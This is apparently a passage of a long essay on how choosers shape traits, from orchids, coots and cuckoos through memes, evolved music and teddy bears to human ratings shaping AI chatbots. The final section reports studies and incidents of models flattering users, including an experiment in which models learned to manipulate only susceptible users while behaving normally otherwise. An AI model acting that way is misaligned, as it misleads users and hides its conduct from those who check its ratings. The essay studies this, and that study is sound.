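Later experiments support the main result. In *Bee-pollination promotes rapid divergent evolution in plants growing in different soils*, Dorey and Schiestl (2024) bred the same kind of plant for eight generations and varied the soil and the presence of aphids. Bumblebee pollination again made the plants more attractive to bumblebees, especially in the richer soil. In *Rapid genomic evolution in Brassica rapa with bumblebee selection in experimental evolution*, Frachon and Schiestl (2024) found that the genomes of the 2017 bumblebee lines had also changed quickly. All three experiments come from one department in Zürich, so replication by an independent group would be useful.

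Experiments like these are rare. *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*, a review of bee orchids and their relatives, notes that biologists can usually reconstruct past selection only by comparing living species, and that these reconstructions are at best plausible.

### Orchids that offer nothing

The flower experiments show that choosers can reshape a lineage, but they are a poor model of devoted care. A bee visits a flower for nectar and goes elsewhere when it runs out, whereas a pug's owner pays for a vet when the dog has trouble breathing.

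Some orchids attract pollinators but give them no reward. Food-deceptive orchids look or smell like nectar-bearing flowers but have no nectar. Sexually deceptive orchids produce scents like those of a female insect, and males pollinate the flowers while trying to find a mate. The word "deceptive" describes the effect on the insect and does not imply that the orchid has any intent.

Insects' ability to learn limits how well floral deception works. According to *Pollinator Behaviour on a Food-Deceptive Orchid Calypso bulbosa and Coflowering Species*, bumblebees can learn to avoid deceptive plants after as few as two to six visits. They probably learn fastest where such plants are common, so deception can become less effective as an orchid spreads. According to the review *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication*, the outcome also depends on how much the deception harms the insects and whether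 they have other flowers to feed from.

An orchid may even benefit when insects find no nectar. Bees that find nectar often move only a short distance, to another flower on the same plant or to a neighbour that may be a close relative. Pollinators of *Calypso bulbosa* usually try one to three flowers and then fly away, which makes inbreeding less likely, but many flowers go unpollinated. *Why Variation in Flower Color May Help Reproductive Success* reports that only 16 per cent of flowers set fruit in a population of the sexually deceptive Australian orchid *Caladenia fulva*, though this is probably enough to keep the population supplied with young plants.

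Variety can slow the insects' learning. *A cognitive analysis of deceptive pollination* reports an experiment that trained stingless bees on artificial flowers in the colours of a deceptive orchid. Bees that had found one colour empty avoided it and tried a clearly different colour, although that was empty too. When the colours formed a gradual series, the bees also avoided the shade next to the one they knew and favoured the most distant one. They visited a patch of empty flowers more often, and stayed longer, when its colours were mixed than when it had a single colour.

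This suggests that a rare colour should do better than a common one in a deceptive species, because fewer insects have learned to avoid it. *Does the Rarity of a Flower's Scent Phenotype in a Deceptive Orchid* explains that the common form should do better in plants that offer nectar, since insects return to the kind of flower that fed them. If so, selection on deceptive flowers would keep several forms in the population rather than push it towards one.

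Field evidence for this is mixed. In *More Than Color*, Sasso, Cafasso and colleagues (2026) followed 245 pyramidal orchids, a species that attracts insects by falsely signalling food, in two Italian populations with white and pink flowers. White plants were the minority in both, at about 34 and 44 per cent, and produced more fruit than pink ones. That fits an advantage for rare forms, but insects may prefer white flowers or respond to their scent, which also differed slightly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to make white the more common colour and see whether its advantage disappeared.

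A study of another species, the early purple orchid, contradicts the idea more directly. In this work by Dormont and colleagues, which Sasso's team cite, the share of purple flowers that set fruit rose from 6 to 27 per cent when a few white plants grew among them, but the white plants still did badly. White ping-pong balls had the same effect on the purple flowers. The white plants and balls apparently drew insects to the patch, which benefited the purple plants beside them.

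### The orange plumes of coot chicks

Adult American coots are dull grey-black waterbirds that feed their young. Their chicks are unusually showy, hatching with long, orange-tipped feathers, a bright red beak, a bald red head and small red nubbins around the face. The colour fades within about three weeks, long before it could attract a mate.

The biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard had suggested how such ornaments might evolve. If parents control the food and, for whatever reason, prefer to feed showier chicks, those chicks will survive more often. Coots seemed a good test of this idea because about half of their chicks starve.

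Bruce Lyon, John Eadie and Linda Hamilton experimented with 90 pairs of coots in British Columbia in 1992 and published the results in 1994. Herreid recounts in *Mom Always Liked You Best*, a teaching case based on the experiment, that they first tried dyeing the chicks, but the chicks became ill. They then found that they could snip off the orange tips and leave the warm black down underneath. In some broods they trimmed every second chick in hatching order, choosing at random whether to start with the first. In other broods they trimmed all the chicks, and in others none.

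The researchers watched from floating hides, counted how often the parents fed each chick, and estimated growth from photographs. In the mixed broods, the parents fed orange chicks more than their trimmed siblings, and the orange chicks grew faster and survived more often.

The fully trimmed broods did as well as the untrimmed ones on every measure. This ruled out the possibilities that trimming had chilled the chicks or that parents had failed to recognise black chicks as their own, since either would have made those broods do badly. Lyon (2018), in *readers wildlife photos 559*, also points out that most of the coot's relatives have plain black chicks and that the ornaments evolved relatively recently, so trimming restored something like the ancestral look. Unlike the samurai crab's face, the orange plumes are not simply a trait inherited from long before there were choosers to favour it.

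The controls also show that the preference is relative, so orange helps a chick only when it has a duller sibling to take food from. A pair that can find enough food for five of its ten chicks would raise five whether all ten were orange or all ten were black. An inherited tendency to be orange could therefore spread through the whole population, and the parents would still raise only as many chicks as before.

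The experiment shows that a parent's response to a chick's looks can determine which chicks live, which no rating study could have shown. It concerns feathers, so it does not fill the gap that Kawaguchi and Waller noted for animals' faces.

### Why coot parents prefer orange

It was still unclear why parents had the preference and who benefited from it. About 40 per cent of coot nests contain at least one egg laid by another female, so one possibility was that a female that produced especially colourful chicks got more care for them from her neighbours.

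In *Extreme offspring ornamentation in American coots is favored by selection within families*, Lyon and Shizuka (2020) measured the colour of 1,431 newly hatched chicks and found that the 54 from eggs laid in other birds' nests were duller than the rest. The later a female lays an egg, the redder the chick, and most females that lay in a neighbour's nest do so before starting their own clutch, so the neighbour receives the duller chicks.

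Within families, redness may help parents find the youngest chicks. For roughly ten days after hatching ends, when most of the deaths occur, a parent feeds whichever chick reaches it first, which favours the older, faster swimmers. The parents then take control by attacking the older chicks and each choosing a favourite, which gets about 80 per cent of the food that parent delivers. Favourites tend to be among the last hatched, and Lyon and Shizuka found that they also tend to be redder.

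In 22 broods that the researchers assembled from chicks hatching at about the same time, redness did not predict which chick became a favourite. Parents therefore seem to use colour only when chicks differ in age. If so, the preference benefits the parents too, by directing food to the smallest surviving chicks, which need it most.

Natural differences in colour had no detectable effect on survival in ordinary broods or in those 22. The trimming experiment had created a much larger contrast than parents normally see, and even then only the later-hatched chicks benefited from their plumes. The experiment shows that a preference for orange could have selected for the ornament, but not that the preference is changing coots now.

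Another difficulty is that when parents favour the redder chicks in a brood, much of the colour difference they select on is not heritable. A chick's redness depends partly on when its mother laid the egg, probably through the amount of red and yellow pigment she put in the yolk, and a chick does not pass on its place in the laying order. Colour also differed between the broods of different mothers. Some of that variation might be genetic, but diet could matter too, since birds cannot make these pigments themselves.

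Lyon and Shizuka acknowledge that a guide to age does not need to be so bright. Parents may have originally preferred another trait, such as the bald red head, whose colour can change quickly and might indicate hunger or cold. Orange feathers could then have spread because they amplified the effect. Or the preference and the plumage may have reinforced each other, well past the point where the colour was useful to the parents. Comparing more species in the coot's family, which vary widely in how showy their chicks are, could help decide between these explanations.

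### The cuckoo's rapid call

A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick pushes out the host's eggs or young soon after hatching. Small hosts such as reed warblers then feed the cuckoo chick as much as they would four chicks of their own. The cuckoo chick is far bigger than a warbler chick, which might seem enough to explain the extra food.

In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether a chick's size alone was enough to make reed warblers feed it as much as a cuckoo chick. They replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick about as large as a cuckoo chick. The warblers brought it much less food than they brought a cuckoo chick, and about as much as they brought a single warbler chick.

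A single cuckoo chick called 5.6 times a second, compared with about 0.3 for a single reed warbler chick, about 3.6 for a whole warbler brood and about one for a blackbird or thrush chick. The researchers put a small loudspeaker beside the lone blackbird or thrush chick and, whenever it begged, played the calls of either a cuckoo or a brood of warblers. With either recording, the warblers raised their feeding to the rate for a cuckoo. Playing the calls of one extra warbler chick to ordinary broods had no such effect, so the parents were not responding merely to added noise.

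In *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, the same team (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) found that reed warblers respond to a combination of the chicks' open mouths and their calls. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, which is too weak a visual signal for the food it needs, so it makes up the difference by calling rapidly. On this account, the call works by triggering a response that the parents already have, so it does not have to be a good imitation of a brood.

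Comparisons between hosts support the same conclusion. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) recorded cuckoos raised by four host species and found that the structure of individual notes differed between the hosts' own chicks but not between the cuckoos. *Nestlings of the common cuckoo do not mimic begging calls* (2020) reports no mimicry of two related species of warbler.

Exaggerated begging brings a lot of food, but warbler chicks don't beg like cuckoos, probably in part because they have to share. Suppose faster calling brings four extra meals. A cuckoo alone in the nest eats all four, while a warbler in a brood of four makes the same effort and gets perhaps one. The warbler also takes food from siblings that carry many of the same genes.

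The cuckoo chick's begging call also fails to increase feeding in some birds. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played recordings at barn swallow nests in north-eastern China, where cuckoos lay mainly in reed warbler nests and only occasionally in swallow nests. Male swallows fed their chicks less often during cuckoo calls than during silence or the calls of swallow chicks. Females also fed their chicks less often, but only during the calls of cuckoos raised by reed warblers. The researchers had expected the cuckoo's call to act as a supernormal stimulus and increase feeding.

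The cuckoo recordings were somewhat quieter than the swallow ones, and the silent hour always came first, which weakens both comparisons. Still, the result is evidence against a sound that every parent finds irresistible. Other parasites' calls may work on more species. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which the calls of the shiny cowbird increased feeding both by house wrens, which it parasitises, and by great tits, which it does not. The great tits' response cannot have evolved through interactions with cowbirds.

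Like the monkeyflower experiments, these playbacks show that a trait raises support today, but they do not show how the call evolved. Explaining that fully would require knowing how far call rate is inherited and how related birds with ordinary nesting habits call.

### Choosers that evolve

Gervasi and Schiestl bought new bumblebees for every generation of plants, so the bees could not evolve in response to the flowers. Bird parents can evolve in response to their chicks. A parent that responds to the right chicks leaves more descendants, and its young may inherit both the response and the trait that triggers it. *Divergent coevolutionary trajectories in parent–offspring interactions and discrimination against brood parasites* describes signs of this in wild blue tits. Researchers swapped whole clutches between nests and found that fathers that strongly adjusted their feeding to brood size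 had young that varied their begging less when hungry.

The coot findings may therefore not apply to dogs. The coot's preference may have evolved because orange marked the chicks that most needed food. If people have an inborn response to baby-like faces, it presumably evolved in response to babies, and a puppy benefits from it as a cuckoo benefits from a warbler's response to begging. Unlike a cuckoo, which destroys the warblers' own brood, a dog may benefit its keeper in return.

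Parasitism harms hosts so much that selection favors those that resist it. Hosts attack cuckoos near the nest and throw out eggs that look wrong, so cuckoo eggs that resemble the host's survive more often, just as rice-like weeds survived in the paddy. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* describes two ways hosts can respond once cuckoo eggs closely match their own. They can become better at telling eggs apart, or their own eggs can evolve a different look, which makes the parasite's easier to spot.

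Some hosts also reject chicks, with similar results. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* describes a bronze-cuckoo in New Caledonia whose chicks resemble the host's in several visual features, including white down. The host's chicks come in a dark and a bright form, but the researchers found only bright cuckoo chicks. Most research has concerned eggs, and biologists know far less about how parasitic chicks get hosts to accept and feed them, according to *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa*.

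Many hosts still accept eggs or chicks that look nothing like their own. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, a conference lecture, offers two explanations, each for different species. Some hosts may not have had time to evolve a defence. Others may have reached a balance with the parasite, in which a stricter host would lose more by rejecting its own young by mistake than it would gain by removing parasites.

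Learning can make such errors especially harmful. Coots learn what their own chicks look like from the first ones to hatch in the nest, and they kill many of the chicks that don't match. If a reed warbler learned in the same way and hatched a cuckoo in its first year, its own young would be gone and the cuckoo would be the only chick it could learn from. It might then reject its own chicks the next time it bred.

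## Records and experiments on memes, toys and tunes

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins argued that selection could work on memes as well as genes. He used the word "meme" for things people pick up by imitation, such as tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots.

### What Dawkins proposed

People copy a meme, such as a tune, when they hear it and later hum it to somebody else. Memes vary because people change what they pass on, by accident or on purpose. They also compete for people's limited memory and time. Memes become common when people remember them for longer, repeat them more often and reproduce them more accurately than others.

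A meme does not have to be true or useful to spread. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, mention two of Dawkins's examples: the annoying advertising jingle and the chain letter that threatens doom to anyone who fails to copy it. Suppose 100 people see each copy of a letter and one of them copies it. The number of new copies then stays the same from round to round. If a threat raises the rate to 1.2 in 100, that number grows by 20% each round and is about 38 times as large after 20 rounds, even if every reader wishes they had never seen the letter.

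Whoever first wrote the threat meant it to make readers act, but the letter itself has no intent, and later versions may contain changes that nobody designed. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) describes two ghostly chain letters on Facebook that someone merged in October 2011 through a clumsy copy and paste. People copied the combined letter more than 300 times, and some tried to repair the join.

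### Copying or rebuilding

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others object that people rarely copy an idea the way a cell copies DNA. A listener takes in part of a story and rebuilds the rest from memory, general knowledge and taste. People with similar minds tend to rebuild it in similar ways, so the story can stay recognisable even though nobody copied it exactly. On this view, shared psychology explains the stability of culture better than selection does.

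*Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (Claidière, Kirby and Sperber, 2012) supports this with experiments in which people learned an artificial language and each person's version was taught to the next. Nobody chose between better and worse versions, yet the languages acquired basic properties of real languages. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* cites a similar result for drum patterns, which quickly became more like rhythms found in music around the world as people copied the patterns.

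Rebuilding can look just like selection. Suppose half the copies of a story have a shocking ending and half a mild one. If people retell both versions accurately but tell the shocking one 1.2 times as often, its share rises from 50 to about 55 per cent in one round. If they tell both equally often, but one in 11 of those who heard the mild ending misremembers it as the shocking one, the share rises by the same amount. A record of how common each version was could not separate the two explanations. An experimenter could separate them by removing the shocking version altogether and seeing whether it returns, because of the two, only misremembering could bring it back.

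The usual reply is that selection and rebuilding can happen together, and Claidière and colleagues accept that selection has a role. People may rebuild two versions equally easily and still prefer to repeat one of them. Mechanical copying also leaves little to rebuild. The objection is therefore strongest for stories people tell from memory and weakest for text they paste.

A second objection is that somebody who knows what people like can write a song or draw a toy to suit them. Preference then shapes the trait through the maker's predictions, and buyers may never see a less appealing version. But makers also guess wrong, and selection can act on their mistakes.

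### Disgusting urban legends

Urban legends are stories that people tell as true, such as the one about a woman who finds teeth in her fried chicken and realises she is eating a rat. Heath and colleagues tested whether people prefer to pass on the more disgusting ones. They chose disgust partly because it is a less obvious emotion to want to share than, for example, amusement.

The researchers first collected 76 legends with at least one disgusting element and added 36 others. Sixty-three students at Duke University rated the stories, with at least eight rating each one. Disgust did not predict which stories the students would pass on when the team looked only at emotions, but it did once the team accounted for other features, such as how plausible the stories seemed. Interest and plausibility were somewhat better predictors than disgust.

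A second study provides better evidence because it altered how disgusting the stories were. It used a mild, a medium and a strong version of 12 of the legends. In one legend, a man buys a soft drink with a dead rat in it. He notices the smell and drinks nothing in the mild version, drinks some of the liquid in the medium version, and swallows pieces of the rat in the strong version. Each of 42 students read all 12 stories at a single level of disgust.

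On a seven-point scale, the students rated their willingness to pass on the strong versions about 0.7 points higher than for the mild ones, although they found the strong versions less plausible. The medium versions did no better than the mild ones. The baby-face experiments showed the reverse pattern, with removing the appealing features mattering more than adding to them.

These were statements about what people would do, and making them took no effort. For a third study, the team counted how many of ten urban-legend websites listed each of the 76 disgusting legends, and how many of seven kinds of disgusting element, such as contact with bodily fluids, each legend contained. Each extra element raised the chance of a listing on one more site by about 20 per cent. The sites aimed to cover widespread legends, so the listings are some evidence of what people really repeat, although the editors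 may have liked disgusting stories themselves. All 76 legends contained at least one disgusting element, so the study could not show whether disgusting legends do better than other kinds.

Eriksson and Coultas (2014), in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, point out that selection can act when people choose to hear a story, when they remember it and when they choose to pass it on. Heath's experiment covers only the last stage. A feature that helps at one stage may not help at another, and some features may have little effect on people's choices. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015), in *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, compared legends containing social information with legends about survival. In one of their studies, 30 young adults showed no significant preference for any type of legend when choosing which to receive or pass on, though a sample that small could easily miss a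 modest effect.

The students in Heath's experiment read finished texts and did not retell them, so the result shows which versions they preferred, separately from any changes they might have made in retelling. The two are hard to separate outside the laboratory. Heath and colleagues accept that storytellers may exaggerate on purpose, or fill gaps in their memory with details that recreate how they felt on first hearing the story. During the Detroit race riot of 1943, a rumour spread through white districts that a woman had been raped on a bridge. In later versions the attacker had also killed her and thrown her baby into the river. People may have repeated the more enraging versions more often, or each teller may have made the story more enraging.

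The same doubt applies to the legends themselves. The team found about half of their 12 stories hard to make any more disgusting, as one would expect after years of either process. Researchers do not always try to separate the two processes. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) list the preference for emotional stories among the "content biases" or "factors of attraction", treating the terms as synonyms, though Sperber's side prefers the second.

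### Copied Facebook posts

Pasted text provides a better test of selection because most copies are exact. Adamic and colleagues studied Facebook posts from April 2009 to October 2011, when users had no share button and had to copy a friend's text by hand. The team traced 4,087 memes through more than 460 million posts, linking each post to the most similar earlier one by a friend to see where each change first appeared.

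One of these memes began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care". People posted one version of it more than 470,000 times. Of the meme's copies, 89 per cent were exact and 11 per cent contained something new. Many changes in the memes probably came from people selecting text carelessly with the mouse. On average, a four-word phrase from the middle of a meme's most popular version appeared in 70 per cent of the other versions, compared with 50 per cent for the last four words.

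Some versions became far more common than others, but that alone is no evidence of preference. Adamic and colleagues compared the counts with a model called the Yule process, in which every copy has the same chance of being copied again and a small fraction of copies start a new version. When changes are rare, the model gives the share of versions that have exactly *y* copies as:

P(y) = 1 / (y(y + 1))

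Under random copying, half of all versions have a single copy, a sixth have two, and one in 1,000 has at least 1,000. The most copied versions get there through luck and an early start. The observed counts followed nearly this distribution in 121 of the 123 largest memes, so most changes to a post probably made little difference to how often people copied it. As with dog breeds, though, a good fit to random copying does not rule out that people preferred some versions.

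To find wording that people favoured, the team compared versions of the same meme with and without a given four-word phrase. Versions containing "paste if you agree" averaged 2.8 times as many copies as those without it, and the ratio was the same for "see how many people". Versions averaged 11 copies if they included a prediction that most readers wouldn't copy the post but a better few would, compared with 7 for versions overall. Versions that accidentally included the labels of Facebook's buttons were a quarter as popular as those without them.

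People also seem to have carried successful phrases from one meme to another. The "won't … will" pattern appeared in 144 memes. In 102 of these, the person who introduced it had already used it in a different meme or had a friend who had. Adamic and colleagues compare this to bacteria passing genes for antibiotic resistance to one another.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. An older version has had longer to collect copies, so a phrase may look effective because it appeared early. The team's list also shows the phrases with the highest ratios, some of which will have ranked high by luck. Giving users randomly chosen versions of the same post would be a fairer test.

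Rebuilding is only a small problem here, but intent is a larger one, because whoever added "if you agree" presumably hoped for more copies. The button labels are better evidence of selection without intent, because people included them by accident and those versions were still copied less.

The health-care meme began as support for President Obama's health reform. Others rewrote it to say that no one should be without a beer, or that no one should die because the government is involved in health care. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), people who posted the health-care version averaged −0.87, while those who posted one about taxes averaged 0.97. Each new author presumably meant to make a joke or a political point, but together they produced a family of posts that nobody had planned and that appealed to people who probably would not have copied the original. The original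 still mattered to the parodies, since 93 per cent of those who posted a version on another subject had a friend who had posted one about health care.

This kind of evolution may have become less common. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that users can now share a post instead of pasting it. People can still favour one post over another, but sharing makes an exact copy, so it doesn't produce new versions.

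### Breeding music from ratings

The clearest cultural case of selection by preference is an experiment that produced music without a composer. In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) started with 100 short loops of computer-made sound. Listeners rated the loops in batches of 20, and the ten highest-rated in each batch became parents. The software mixed the parents' features, added random changes and put the offspring into the population. The team ran this for 2,513 generations with 6,931 listeners.

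The loops soon turned into music, partly because they acquired pleasing chords and rhythms. Afterwards, listeners rated loops from different generations side by side. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, the loops' average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off.

To find out why progress stopped, MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, which divides any change in a population's average into two parts:

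change in average = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here *z* is a loop's quality, *w* is its number of offspring relative to the average, and Δ*z* is the offspring's quality minus the parent's. The first term is selection, the same covariance as the selection differential in the breeder's equation. The second term is the average change during copying, weighted by number of offspring.

Suppose the loops average 3.0 and the chosen parents average 3.4. If offspring score 0.1 lower than their parents, the next generation averages 3.3. If they score 0.4 lower, it averages 3.0 again, even though the listeners are just as selective. The team found that this kind of loss, in the second term, caused most of the slowdown. A likely reason is that good music depends on parts that fit together, and random mixing breaks up a good combination more easily than a poor one.

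Neither objection weakens the experiment itself much. Software copied the tunes, so nobody rebuilt one from memory, and the changes were random, so nobody aimed them at the audience. But The Conversation's *Artificial selection on music and on rappers* notes that the listeners knew they were trying to make a better-sounding loop, which brings them closer to Darwin's methodical breeders than to gardeners who kept the best pear. Still, no listener had a particular tune in mind or controlled the result. One of the researchers explains in *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) that the software could already make fairly good music for a single user, and that the team wanted to know whether hundreds of listeners could do the same.

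The objections matter more when one applies the result to real music. Claidière and colleagues argue that the experiment made selection look important by making changes rare and random. Musicians alter tunes often, and in ways that they and their listeners already like. If most of the improvement happens as people write and learn songs, the audience's choices contribute less. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* reasonably concludes that a theory of music needs to include both makers and listeners. *The cultural evolution of distortion in music* combines the two approaches in a model where a musical feature spreads partly because it appeals to existing tendencies of the human mind and partly because people copy the tastes of those around them.

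### Mickey Mouse and the teddy bear

Toys and cartoon characters are at the other extreme, because professionals design them. In 1979 Gould, in *Mickey Mouse Meets Konrad Lorenz*, measured how Mickey Mouse had changed over about fifty years. He used calipers on three drawings, from the early 1930s, 1947 and the 1970s. All three of his measurements moved steadily towards the proportions of a child:

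| | Early 1930s | 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Eye height ÷ head length | 27% | 42% |
| Head length ÷ body length | 42.7% | 48.1% |
| Nose to front ear ÷ nose to rear ear | 71.7% | 95.6% |

The last row stands in for the forehead. The artists always drew Mickey's head as a circle, so they could not make it bulge, but moving the ears back gave the same impression.

Gould doubted that the artists fully realised what they were doing, since the changes came piecemeal, and he called their discovery unconscious. His own essay gives some reason to think they knew more than that, because they could evidently make a mouse look more adult when the story required it. For a 1936 film they gave Mickey a disreputable rival, Mortimer, whose head was 29 per cent of his body length and whose snout was 80 per cent of his head length, compared with 45 and 49 per cent for Mickey.

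The public did put pressure on the studio by writing in to complain whenever Mickey misbehaved, according to a history of Disney's work that Gould quotes. But they were complaining about his conduct, and the artists may have softened his face to match his new manners. Audiences also never chose between Mickeys with larger and smaller eyes. One studio kept redrawing one character, which looks more like redesign guided by taste than like selection.

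Teddy bears are a better candidate because many firms make them and buyers choose among them. In *The Evolution of the Teddy Bear*, Hinde and Barden (1985) measured bears from an exhibition at the Cambridge Folk Museum. The oldest, from 1903, had a low forehead and a long snout, like a real bear. Later bears tended to have higher foreheads (a rank correlation with date of 0.52) and shorter snouts (−0.74), though the snout had stopped shrinking by the 1930s. Hinde and Barden suggested that designs that sell well one year take up more shelf space the next.

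The museum had only about 15 bears. Borredon, Bulamac and colleagues (2025), in *Did Teddy Bears Culturally Evolve to Be Cuter?*, repeated the study with photographs of 250 bears made by eight manufacturers between the 1900s and the 1980s. They registered their predictions and methods in advance. Foreheads became higher, but the correlation with date was only 0.25. Neither eye size nor head roundness increased significantly. The team could not measure snouts because most photographs showed the bears from the front, so the evidence for a change in snouts, the strongest trend in the original study, still comes only from the museum's bears.

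Some of the trend may come from which bears people kept. Both studies measured surviving bears, and a museum or a collector's guide may over-represent attractive ones. Borredon and colleagues think this could explain why the museum bears showed a stronger trend. They also found that firms sometimes reissued old designs under new names, which makes dates unreliable.

If preference did change the bears, it is unclear whose. In *The survival of the cutest*, Morris, Reddy and Bunting (1995) offered children a choice of bears with baby-like or adult features. Children aged 6 and 8 preferred the baby-like bears, but 4-year-olds did not. The team concluded that young children, the supposed customers, were not causing the change.

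East Carolina University's *Selection for Infantile Characteristics in Teddy Bears* reports that 17 of the 4-year-olds chose an adult-featured bear and 7 a baby-like one, while the older children chose baby-like bears by 41 to 13. The page infers that young children prefer adult features, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. If each child chose once and had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 7 would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The page also concludes that the bears' function is to please adults and older children, which is plausible because parents usually pay, but the experiment tested no parents.

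Hinde and Barden themselves raised the problem that toymakers know what sells, so new designs are likely to follow what buyers already favour. Popular bears may also teach people what a bear should look like, so the preference could be partly a result of the trend. Sales figures for long- and short-snouted bears from the same years would show how much buyers' choices drove the change, but none of these studies had them. Without them, the case for selection by buyers is plausible but weak. Cheaper materials or simpler patterns could also have changed a bear's face, even if nobody found the new one cuter.

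The traits that sell a bear may also differ from those that make its owner love it. Discover's *The Psychology Behind Cuddling a Teddy Bear* reports research in which an emotional bond was the strongest factor in whether people found a bear comforting, ahead of size and softness. That bond mostly forms after the sale. An owner may keep a worn bear for decades, but the factory makes more of that design only if other people buy it.

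## Attachment to AI systems and what was selected

People can grow as fond of a chatbot as of a teddy bear, but their fondness affects later chatbots only if it reaches someone who decides what to keep. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes text using billions of numbers called weights, which its makers set by training. Everyone who picks the same version uses the same weights, and an affectionate conversation leaves those weights as they were. Human preference can still act on AI systems in three places:

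| | What varies | Who chooses | What is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Answers to the same prompt | People who rate the answers | A tendency to give answers like the ones they rated highly |
| Choice among versions | Finished models | Test users, customers and the company | The version that the company keeps running |
| Copying | Prompts, saved personas and posts | Users who paste and share them | Text that can bring out a similar persona, or character, in another conversation |

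The evidence of selection is best for training, where attachment matters least.

### Ratings and flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. It first trains a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers to a prompt, and the company scores them on qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. It adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate. If people give high scores to flattery, training will produce sycophancy, whether or not anyone intended it.

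In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing data on which AI answers people preferred. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and automated scorers trained on such choices sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above a correct one.

Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In their experiments, about 1,600 participants rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering system again, even though the flattery made them less willing to patch up a quarrel. Willingness to use a system again is closer to supporting it than a high rating is, but people can say they are willing without committing to anything.

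In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users played by other language models. Some of the models learned to manipulate users to win approval. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. A company that watched only the average rating could easily miss this. If harmful answers raised the rating from 3 to 5 among that 2 per cent and everyone else's rating stayed at 3, the overall average would rise only to 3.04. Because the researchers set up how the simulated users would react, the experiment shows that training can favour manipulation, but not how often real users reward it.

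On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It attributed the behaviour partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It said the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

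That can happen without any change in users' taste. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on the thumbs data. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the thumbs data 20 per cent, the candid answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weights are 60 and 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

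*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, which also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The episode is probably the clearest case of users' preferences changing an AI system's character without anyone intending it. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed the model's memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI reported no comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The episode is also poor evidence of attachment, because someone can give a thumbs-up in a second and never use the chatbot again.

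### Testing versions on users

Users also influenced the April update by helping OpenAI choose which version to release. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times report by Hill and Valentino-DeVries reprinted in Khaleej Times, describes how engineers made many versions and narrowed them down to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing how they responded. The standout was a version known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

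The Decoder, summarising the same report, adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. A return visit is better evidence of attachment than a thumbs-up, but people also return daily to tools they simply find useful, such as spreadsheets. Return visits also don't show that the product is good for people. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

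Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the new model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users in the A/B test liked it. This was selection among versions, even if it lasted only a few days, because the versions varied and the company released the one that users' behaviour favoured. It is less clear that users selected the flattery, because the test compared whole models. People may have preferred the new model for its tone or its memory, with the flattery as a by-product.

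Users later fought to keep an earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had gone back to, not the version that won this test. Some people were also attached before the April release. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders were getting emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company brought the model back as an option within days. In its retirement notice for GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) said that some paying subscribers had wanted more time to adapt and had preferred the model's warmth and conversational style.

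Many of the protesters were attached to GPT-4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks, with 6 per cent doing both.

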